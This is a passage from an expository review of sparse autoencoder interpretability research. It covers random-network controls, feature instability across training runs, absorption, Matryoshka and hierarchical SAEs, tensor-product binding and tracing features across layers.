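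The editing score also has a high floor, because an edit that changed nothing would fail on the intended fact but preserve all the others, scoring about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one restricted dictionary had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. Scores in Gemma's layer 19 were just as close together, so at those two sites the editing score barely distinguished a working dictionary from a broken one.

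Descriptions were nearly as accurate for soft-frozen features (0.88) as for fully trained ones (0.90), on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The small gap makes sense because a description covers when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was free to learn. Freezing the encoder is the harder test, and only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 there. The controls still cast serious doubt on the benchmarks, because a probing score of 0.72 is poor evidence for learned directions if random directions can reach 0.69.

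The same study tested whether SAEs recover features known in advance. The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where restricted TopK SAEs again performed almost as well as the full version.

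### Training the same SAE again

If a dictionary lists the units that a model uses, training a second SAE on the same data should produce much the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

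Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 features each shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training.

Many of the unshared features were readable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on short groups of letters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses readable features that appear in another run, and a good description does not show that a feature will appear again if training is repeated.

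Features that fail to reappear when an SAE is retrained may be unimportant, or they may be different descriptions of the same thing. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tested both ideas in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), using 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the model and dictionary size differed and a match required only similar decoder directions.

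The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to next-token predictions, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire. But this test measures average effects over ordinary text, so it could miss a rare feature that is important in the few passages where it fires. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

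There was also good evidence that different runs represent the same thing with different features. The unstable features from one run lay in a limited region of the activation space, and those from other runs lay in nearly the same region. In an artificial example, 80 features pointed in general directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but a feature for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that features can be unstable for this reason, but not that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

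The SAE's design makes a large difference. The table compares designs with roughly 60 active features, including JumpReLU, in which each feature has its own learned threshold.

| SAE | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |

The oldest design is the most stable, but it reconstructs the activations less well. Among later designs, JumpReLU has about a third as many unstable features as TopK at almost the same explained variance. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often across runs, with almost no loss in reconstruction. More training made TopK more stable, but its share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Stability doesn't prove that the features are correct, because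 a design could produce the same mistake in every run.

Stability does distinguish a trained network from a random one, which description scores failed to do. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had accurate descriptions.

Standard benchmarks don't show whether an SAE has been trained on enough data for its dictionary to stabilize. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Over the same range, reconstruction and probing scores stayed close to the reference, and feature descriptions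 were sometimes more accurate with less data.

### What the reconstruction loses

Explained variance does not measure how much the unexplained part matters to the model. A more direct test is to replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Papers often report the result as "loss recovered", where 100% is the original model and 0% is the model with the activation replaced by zeros. A high percentage is easy to get because replacing the activation with zeros makes the model's predictions much worse.

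Suppose a model's original loss is 2.0, replacing its activations with zeros raises the loss to 12.0, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.3. The SAE has recovered 97% of the loss. But if lowering the loss from 2.3 to 2.0 takes ten times as much training compute, the model with the reconstruction predicts text no better than one trained with a tenth of the compute.

Inserting reconstructions from a TopK SAE into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, as *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) reports. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), and it is rough because it relies on an estimate of how loss falls with compute. The newer comparisons by Korznikov and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues give no compute equivalent, so it is hard to tell whether later designs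 have narrowed the gap.

A loss this large is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete account of a layer. It could come from concepts missing from the dictionary or from small errors in the strengths of the features it has, and the total does not separate the two. Errors may also build up when someone replaces several layers at once to follow a computation.

### Google DeepMind's practical tests

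A dictionary could fail these comparisons and still be useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks that were absent from the detector's training data. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new tricks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

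The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that this was not a fair test of whether SAEs decompose activations well, since even a perfect dictionary might not produce a better classifier. His objection doesn't apply to another result from Smith and colleagues, in which a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the new tricks than one trained on the original activations. Both probes used the same method of classification, so the SAE must have lost or distorted information that the task needed.

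SAEs did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples. Simpler methods may do this just as well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results without SAEs when they looked for misleading correlations and poor-quality data.

The DeepMind team made basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among several. It cited its own results and other groups' failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a wider move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods judged by their performance on practical tasks.

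### Which claims need a control

A claim about when a feature fires only needs to be checked against the text. Bricken and colleagues did this for Arabic script by counting how common the script was in their data, and none of the results from random networks or repeated training undermines that count.

A claim that the model learned a concept needs a comparison with a random network. Researchers have made that comparison for samples of features, but the results don't establish whether training produced any particular feature. For the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a proper control would be to train an SAE on a random version of the model and look for a feature that also separates bugs from typos in prose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests finer controls, such as randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained model. These could help show where in the network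 and when in training a concept arises.

The stronger claim that a feature is one of the model's own units requires, at minimum, that the feature reappear when the SAE is retrained from different starting weights. About half of the features in a TopK dictionary for GPT-2 did. Reappearing shows that a feature isn't an accident of the starting weights, but the feature might still be a compound that the SAE has stored as a single unit. The claim that a dictionary captures everything at a layer also has a control, which the GPT-4 dictionary clearly failed. To test claims about what a feature causes, researchers need to compare removing it with removing random features of similar strength and frequency.

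## Theory and toy models: telling basic concepts from compounds

Training an SAE favours short lists of active features, but the shortest list may not match the concepts the model uses. The SAE may therefore learn a compound such as "blue square" where the model uses the basic concepts "blue" and "square", or the reverse.

### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose a model represents nine colours and nine shapes, and every scene contains k of each. An SAE could learn one feature for each concept, 18 in total, of which 2k would be active at once. It could instead learn one feature for each colour-shape pair, 81 in total. If each pair feature fires whenever its colour and shape are both present, k² would be active at once.

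| Colours and shapes present (k of each) | L0 with 18 basic features | L0 with 81 pair features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

Both dictionaries can rebuild the activations exactly if the concepts present are equally strong and each pair's direction is the sum of its parts' directions. By this count, the dictionary of pairs is sparser when k is 1, the two tie when k is 2, and the dictionary of basic features is sparser when k is 3.

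The L1 penalty leads to a different result because it depends on total strength. If the basic directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the sum of two has length √2, about 1.41. The SAE keeps every direction at length 1, so a pair feature needs a strength of 1.41 to reproduce one blue square, while two basic features need a total of 2. For larger k, the totals are 1.41k and 2k. The L1 penalty therefore favours pairs at every value of k, as long as the dictionary has room for all 81.

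Neither calculation depends on what the model's later layers do. A later layer might have one neuron that responds to anything blue, or separate neurons for blue squares and blue circles. The earlier activations that the SAE is trained on would be the same in both cases, and so would the SAE. The model might use the less sparse set of concepts because it makes some later computation easier. Activations also contain structure from the text that the model may never use, which is why SAEs find readable features even in networks with random weights. If this argument is right, better SAE designs can't solve the problem on their own, because one layer's activations don't contain information about which concepts the model uses later.

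SAE features that often fire together may still give some clues about how concepts combine, especially when one concept implies another. But this probably works in only a few cases, and it is unclear how these groups of features relate to the model's own encoding. A more ambitious reply is that real text contains enough different combinations of concepts to single out one sparse dictionary. Other researchers accept the argument and turn to methods that use several layers.

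### Toy models that learned pairs

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAEs learn compounds, using a network so small that the correct features were known. The data had two families of two concepts, and every input contained one concept from each family. The network compressed the four concepts into two numbers. It stored the members of each family as opposite directions, with one family along the horizontal axis and the other along the vertical.

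A correct SAE would have learned four features along the axes. Most of the SAEs learned the four diagonals instead, each of which stands for a pair of concepts. When the two concepts in an input were always equally strong, only one of five SAEs found any correct features. Changing the learning rate and the weight of the penalty didn't fix this. An extra penalty for similar directions didn't help either, because the four diagonals are spread out as evenly as the four axes.

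Anders and colleagues acknowledge that if every input is a pair, pairs are arguably the natural units. They therefore varied the two strengths independently, but the SAEs learned pairs even more cleanly. They also tried data in which 75% of the inputs contained only one concept. More SAEs then found the correct features, but not reliably.

The penalty favors the correct features on that last dataset, so training probably got stuck on a worse solution in the runs that failed. Rebuilding a lone concept from two diagonals takes a total strength of 1.41, compared with 1 for the correct feature. If concepts always appear with strength 1, the average total over the whole dataset is 1.41 for the diagonals and 1.25 for the correct features.

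Two families of two concepts each are also a special case, because they form four pairs, as many as there are concepts. With n concepts in each family, there are n² pairs but only 2n concepts, so each pair is much rarer than either concept in it. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to learn the basic concepts when n is large, unless two particular concepts nearly always occur together.

### Absorption

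Some concepts always occur with another concept because they imply it. For example, any input that contains the word "short" also contains a word that starts with S. An SAE could represent the word with two features, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". But it can activate one feature instead of two by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. The reconstruction is the same, but the general feature now fires on words that start with S except "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem absorption in *A is for Absorption* and showed how common it is.

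Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in artificial data with four concepts whose directions were at right angles. One concept was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE found all four. They then changed the data so that one of the rarer concepts appeared only together with the common one. The feature for the common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer concept was present, and the rarer concept's feature pointed along the sum of the two concepts' directions. The SAE still found the other two concepts correctly. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation.

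They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. One feature in a layer-3 dictionary seemed to detect words that start with S fairly accurately. But it didn't fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe could read its first letter from the activation. Another feature fired on "short" and its variants. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the general feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

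Ablation showed that the model used the first-letter information in its feature for the word "short". When the model processed that word, removing this feature reduced its preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" part out of the feature's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words whose first letter the probe identified correctly but on which none of the SAE's main features for that letter fired. They counted a case as absorption only if one other feature pointed partly in the letter's direction and ablating it had a much larger effect than ablating any other feature. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe identified correctly. All the SAEs they tested, including hundreds for Gemma, showed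 some absorption. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. The true rate is probably higher, since the measure misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the general feature still fires weakly.

Absorption is a particular problem in the search for rules because it creates false exceptions. In a feature for "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'", the exception comes from the SAE, although it looks like a condition that the model checks. The feature's strongest examples would never show this exception.

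### Moving features between dictionaries

If larger dictionaries split and absorb features, is there a right size? *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this mainly with eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

Their first method, SAE stitching, inserts a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented much the same information, and the inserted feature counts it twice. The researchers then replace the similar features in the smaller dictionary with the larger dictionary's versions. Testing every combination would take too long, so they use the similarity between feature directions to predict which case applies.

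Both kinds were common. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". So the errors of smaller dictionaries come partly from missing information, not only from describing things too coarsely. Among the features that did have matches, some resembled several features in the smaller dictionary at once, as we would expect of a compound such as "blue square".

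Leask and colleagues then tried to break such features into parts with a second SAE, called a meta-SAE. It is trained on the feature directions of another SAE, rather than on activations, to rebuild each direction from a few shared parts. Theirs had 2,304 parts and used about four for each of the first SAE's 49,152 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

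The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with a dictionary about the size of the meta-SAE's, so features in large dictionaries seem to be partly made of features from small ones. This is good evidence that a large dictionary isn't a list of indivisible units, but weaker evidence that the model builds "Einstein" out of these parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, and the rest could include whatever is specific to Einstein. Some of the parts also look like associations. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, but Californian cities are hardly part of what "Android" means. A model could use "Android" as a basic concept and still give it a direction close to those of related concepts.

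### Matryoshka SAEs

Absorption happens because a specific feature can take over the work of a general one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, prevent this by making part of the dictionary work without the rest. They named the design after Russian nesting dolls. Training adds up several reconstruction errors:

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

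In their main experiment, x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the first 2,048 features alone, x̂₂ uses the first 6,144, and x̂₅ uses all 65,536. Suppose a feature for female names is in the first group and one for "Lily" is in the last. If the general feature stopped firing on "Lily", the first four reconstructions would get worse, since they can't use the specific feature. The general feature therefore keeps firing, and the specific one only has to add what is particular to "Lily".

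Bussmann and colleagues compared the design with a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using the first-letter test. Both SAEs averaged 40 active features.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduced absorption with only a small loss in reconstruction, although they took about 50% longer to train. They were also better at isolating concepts so that researchers could remove one without affecting others. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features appear in every training run.

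The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs learn fewer compounds is less direct. Bussmann and colleagues measured how similar each feature is to its nearest neighbour in the dictionary, and the average was lower for Matryoshka SAEs. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same measure for its hierarchical design. Compounds that share a part should have similar directions. For example, if "blue", "square" and "circle" are at right angles, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. But two basic concepts can also have similar directions because the model uses them in similar ways, so the measure can't distinguish compounds from similar basic concepts.

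### Do features form hierarchies?

Low absorption on first letters doesn't mean a dictionary organises its concepts well in general. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out what a good hierarchy requires and tested six kinds of SAE. A parent feature should be broader than its children, and the children should resemble one another. When a child such as "tennis racket" fires, its parent "tennis" should fire too, usually at least as strongly. When the parent fires, at least one child should often fire too, and the activations of parent and child should tend to rise together.

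The tests used image representations, including those inside Google's Gemma 4 E2B, so the results may not carry over to text. For most of the SAEs, the researchers had to build the hierarchy themselves by finding features that usually fire when another one does. An ordinary TopK SAE already produced sensible groups, with clear differences between broad (parent) and specific (child) features. But the strengths of parents and children were often inconsistent, and even when both fired, a stronger child tended to go with a weaker parent. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, and they found it in Matryoshka SAEs too.

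Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was another Matryoshka version, which nests the number of active features instead of the dictionary size. On representations from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, it placed 1,147 features at the third level or deeper, compared with 2 for the version with nested dictionaries. One of its hierarchies went from birds to chickens and then to roosters, hens and eggs. Another grouped swimming pools with billiard tables, presumably because captions use the word "pool" for both.

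Forcing a hierarchy on the SAE did not work well. In one design with parents and children fixed from the start, the children fired with their parents but were usually no more specific, so the hierarchy had little meaning. Consistently firing together is therefore not enough to show that one concept is a special case of another.

### Atomic features

These results suggest that designers need to build hierarchies into SAEs. But Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that larger ordinary SAEs could solve much of the problem if enough features can be active at once. Their theory also offers an answer to the argument that a single layer can't determine the right dictionary.

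The theory assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K directions out of a total of M, with no negative strengths. The directions must differ enough for the activation to determine the strengths. Every set of K features must also occur together somewhere, at strengths that vary freely. Peng and colleagues proved that under these conditions the dictionary is unique in a strong sense:

- No other dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with a lower maximum number of active features.
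- Any other dictionary with the same M and K is the same one in a different order.
- A dictionary with fewer than M features must sometimes have at least 2K active.

They call the features of this unique dictionary atomic. The definition avoids the ambiguity in the coloured-shapes example by requiring many more combinations than the example contains. When every scene has exactly one colour and one shape, K is 2, but "blue" and "red" never occur together, so the theorem doesn't apply. Whether it applies to a language model depends on how freely the model's concepts combine.

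Real dictionaries are too small to hold every feature. Peng and colleagues also proved that, under similar conditions and with a suitable number of active features, a small dictionary still recovers the atomic features most common in its training data. A larger one recovers those and some rarer ones. The researchers tested three consequences with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector.

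Features from small dictionaries should also appear in larger ones, and about 70% of those in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. SAEs trained on different collections of text should also share features. Their overlap was 26–59%, compared with at most 15%, and usually close to zero, for principal component analysis. Finally, a general feature that disappears as dictionaries grow should reappear once they are large enough. The table shows, for each beginning, the share of words that activated the best "starts with a" feature in one of the two models.

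| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Peng and colleagues explain this with pets, dogs and cats. A dictionary with room for only one feature learns a general "pet" feature. With room for two, the best choice is one feature for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", mixtures that they call molecules. No single feature then fires on every pet. With room for three, the dictionary can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

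In this experiment, the number of active features increased along with dictionary size, from 32 in the smallest SAEs to as many as 128 in the larger ones. The dip disappeared when the small SAEs also had 128 active features. The general feature may therefore have been missing mainly because L0 was too low, which fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption is more common when L0 is low.

The results count against the view that features simply become narrower as dictionaries grow. They are less decisive about whether the surviving features are atomic, because a sufficiently common compound could also survive. The theory also defines atomic features by how concisely they describe the activations, which may not match what a model uses. The experiments couldn't test the difference because the vectors were the models' final outputs, so no later layers used them. Peng and colleagues suggest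 testing residual streams next.

### Adding an adjective

If features stand for separate properties, the features for "yellow shovel" should roughly be those for "shovel" plus those for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) checked this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. In artificial data made from known directions, the features a large enough SAE found for a combination were close to those for its parts put together.

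Language models were much less predictable. The researchers added up to five compatible adjectives to each of 200 nouns, in sentences of the form "This is a yellow shovel," and recorded which features were active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the features that had been active without them. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth. Models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters showed broadly the same pattern.

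Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers and found that, in the middle of the network, about 60% of the lost features had been active before the layer where they went missing. Most of these were close to their firing threshold on the noun, so the model had not strongly suppressed them. The information may have been present earlier and then faded from that position.

Absorption could also switch features off, if a "yellow shovel" feature took over from the "shovel" feature. Bolik and colleagues consider this an incomplete explanation, because Matryoshka SAEs, which have a low absorption rate in tests on first letters, showed similar losses. That is reasonable evidence, but the rate could be higher for nouns with adjectives.

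Word order also offers a more ordinary explanation for part of the loss. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes straight after "a", and in "This is a yellow shovel" it doesn't. A feature for nouns directly after an article should switch off in the second sentence, even if it works well. The study therefore shows that we can't read the features active on "shovel" as a list of the shovel's properties, but not that the model lacks a stable concept of a shovel.

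### Binding concepts to roles

Even a perfectly stable set of features would leave out how concepts are related. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three concepts, so a code that simply adds concepts together represents both sentences identically. For the same reason, it can't record which colour goes with which shape. To distinguish the two sentences, the model has to attach each concept to its role, which is called binding.

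One solution is a separate direction for each combination of a word and a role, such as "dog as subject" and "dog as object". This works, but it doesn't represent what the two have in common. A tensor product representation builds the combinations from shared parts. It has one vector for each word, called a filler, and one for each role. To bind them, it multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, which gives a grid of numbers. The grids for all the words in the sentence are then added together:

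h = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ

As a small example without the verb, let "dog" be (1, 0) and "man" be (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). The first number in a filler gives the row of the grid, and the first number in a role gives the column.

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Man bites dog | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The sentences now have different representations. To find the subject, we multiply the grid by the subject vector, which picks out the first column. This gives (1, 0), or "dog", for the first sentence and (0, 1), or "man", for the second. The same operation finds the subject whatever the word is. With more than two roles, we can still recover the subject exactly if no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

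Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether language models represent sentences this way. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs, and took each model's activation at the full stop. They learned vectors for the words and the roles, and a linear map from the grid to the activation. Together, the vectors and the map explained over 60% of the variance in the activations of three language models, including Qwen3-8B, and over 90% in three models designed to represent whole texts.

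They then used the learned vectors to construct an SAE without training it. It had one feature for each combination of word and role, so "actor as subject" and "actor as object" were separate features. To detect "actor as subject", the encoder undoes the linear map, reads out the subject, and takes its dot product with the vector for "actor". These steps are all linear, so they fit into an ordinary SAE encoder.

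The constructed SAEs explained 96% of the variance on average, compared with 98% for trained TopK SAEs. Zhang and McCoy also measured how often a feature was more active on a sentence that contained its combination than on one that didn't, where guessing would give 50%. The constructed SAEs scored between 95% and nearly 100%, and the TopK SAEs between 73% and 98%. The constructed SAEs had an advantage, since the researchers specified in advance which words and roles their features would represent. Still, the results show an SAE can work well while leaving out how its features are related. Its dictionary would list "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as two separate units, although each is a compound of a word and a role.

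The usual tests for compounds could miss those formed by binding. The similarity of two bound combinations is the similarity of their fillers multiplied by the similarity of their roles. If the subject and object roles are at right angles, "actor as subject" and "actor as object" are too, at least before the linear map. A measure based on similar directions would then show no similarity between them, even though both contain "actor". A meta-SAE would have the same difficulty, because it breaks directions into sums of parts, and binding multiplies the parts.

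Zhang and McCoy also tested whether this structure affects what a model does. They gave language models a sentence such as "the linguist will see the student", followed by "the student will be seen by the", and changed the activations to make the models name a different subject. Changes calculated from the filler and role vectors had almost exactly the same effects as copying activations from a sentence with the other subject. But a flat list with one direction for each combination would allow the same edits, by subtracting "linguist as subject" and adding "actor as subject".

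Combinations absent from the training data provide a better test. A flat list has no direction for a combination it hasn't seen, whereas a tensor product can build one from a known word and a known role. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy left out some combinations when they learned the vectors, and the vectors still worked on sentences containing those combinations. This supports the idea that combinations share fillers and roles, though only for sentences with one fixed structure whose roles the researchers had specified in advance.

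## Comparing features between layers

Since the residual stream carries information forward, the same concept should appear in the dictionaries of several layers. It is hard to trace because researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and training leaves the features in no particular order. Feature 3,465 at layer 4 has no particular connection to feature 3,465 at layer 5. To follow a concept through the model, researchers first have to work out which feature at the next layer, if any, corresponds to it.

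Features at different layers can be compared by their directions or by the tokens they fire on. Two features may fire on the same tokens but point in different directions, because a layer may move a concept to a new direction without changing when it is present. Training also introduces differences. Paulo and Belrose showed that even two SAEs for the same layer can learn different features. If a feature has no match at the next layer, the model may have stopped representing the concept, or the second SAE may have divided up the activations differently.

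### Features that fire together

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared features by when they fire. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, using existing SAEs for its twelve layers, each with 24,576 features. They compared each feature with every feature at the next layer, about 6 billion pairs.

Their first measure was the Pearson correlation between the two features' strengths. The other three only count the tokens on which each feature is active, which they defined as reaching at least 20% of its maximum strength. Suppose an earlier feature is active on 100 tokens and a later one on 50, and that they share 40 of these:

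| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | Tokens with both features active, out of those with at least one | 40/110 = 0.36 |
| Sufficiency | How often the later feature is active when the earlier one is | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| Necessity | How often the earlier feature is active when the later one is | 40/50 = 0.80 |

The researchers counted a feature as passed on if its correlation with some feature at the next layer was at least 0.95. They chose this threshold by reading descriptions of paired features and judging whether they meant the same thing. More than half of the features appeared or disappeared from one layer to the next, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers.

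One feature that was passed on between layers fires on the word "panic". It had a close counterpart at each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. The automated descriptions were less consistent, ranging from "instances of the word 'panic'" to "a sense of urgency or crisis". Comparing descriptions would have suggested that the concept had changed, even though the firing pattern barely changed.

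A threshold of 0.95 is strict, so many of the features that "disappeared" probably have a clearly related feature at the next layer. For example, a feature for long number sequences at layer 8 had a correlation of 0.82 with one for phone numbers at layer 9. Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the next SAE had failed to capture the missing features. They looked for each feature's old direction in the part of the next layer's activation that the SAE did not reconstruct, and found no sign of it. But this check would miss a feature that had moved to a new direction.

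### Near-Boolean combinations

Some later features looked like logical combinations of two earlier ones. To find possible AND combinations, the researchers searched for later features with exactly two earlier features whose necessity was at least 0.999. One such feature, at layer 2, fires on mentions of Estonia. Of its two earlier features, both at layer 1, one fires on places in the Baltic region and the other fires on a mixture of place names, especially Estonia, and people connected with legal matters.

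Suppose the Estonia feature is active on 1,000 tokens. With a necessity of 0.999, each layer-1 feature is missing from at most one of them, so both are active on at least 998. This fits "Baltic AND Estonia-like name", but a true AND feature must also be active whenever both inputs are, which necessity doesn't measure. If the two layer-1 features were active together on 5,000 tokens, necessity would still be 0.999, but the Estonia feature would be active on only about a fifth of those tokens.

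The candidates for OR have the opposite gap, with evidence of sufficiency but not necessity. Two layer-0 features fire on names containing "Life", one for various organisations and the other for names such as MetLife Stadium and Half-Life. Whenever either is active, a layer-1 feature for "Life" is almost always active too. But the layer-1 feature might also fire on many tokens where neither layer-0 feature is active.

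SAE training could also produce such pairs without any computation in the model. If the SAE at one layer splits "Life" into two features and the SAE at the next layer keeps it as one feature, the statistics will look like an OR. The same concern applies to features that seem to become more specific. In one example, a layer-2 feature fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a layer-4 feature fires on the word only in court cases. Attention could well have brought in the legal context between these layers, but the second SAE might also have split a concept that the first left whole.

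Balcells and colleagues gave examples of combined and specialised features but did not estimate how common either kind is, so the examples are best read as suggestions about where to look for composition.

### Features that point the same way

Comparing feature directions requires only the SAEs' weights, and it gives different results for the same GPT-2 SAEs. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted a feature as lost if no direction at the next layer had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with it. By this measure, 86.8% of features were lost between layers 0 and 1, 16.0% between layers 1 and 2, and 30–40% at each later step.

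Feature turnover is highest in the later layers when measured by firing, but the sharpest change in feature directions comes at the start. This early change makes sense because the first of these SAEs describes the tokens' starting vectors, before any layer has acted on them. A model's first layer could change the direction that represents a word without changing which tokens the word's feature fires on.

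The choice of threshold also matters here. In Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of features were lost at each step after the first few layers. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 more strictly, pairing every feature with exactly one feature at the next layer. They first rescaled the SAEs' weights, because activations grow from layer to layer and a feature's direction alone doesn't reflect its usual strength. They then chose the pairing with the smallest total distance between the weights, and a language model compared the descriptions of the two features in each pair.

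Almost no feature pairs before about layer 10 had the same meaning, and the share that did rose after that. Balagansky and colleagues attributed this mainly to the SAEs in early layers, which differ widely in how many features they activate. One-to-one pairing also forces a match on features that have no counterpart, and it can't represent a concept that splits in two or merges with another.

### One dictionary for every layer

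Another approach avoids the need to match features between layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on activations from all of a model's layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. Each feature then has the same direction in every layer, and one can record the layers where it is active. The SAE reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs do.

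On a single prompt, most features were active at only one layer, but over 10 million tokens, the same features were active at many different layers. The researchers had expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active at later ones, since the residual stream preserves information. They did confirm that a token's activations at neighbouring layers are similar, especially in larger models.

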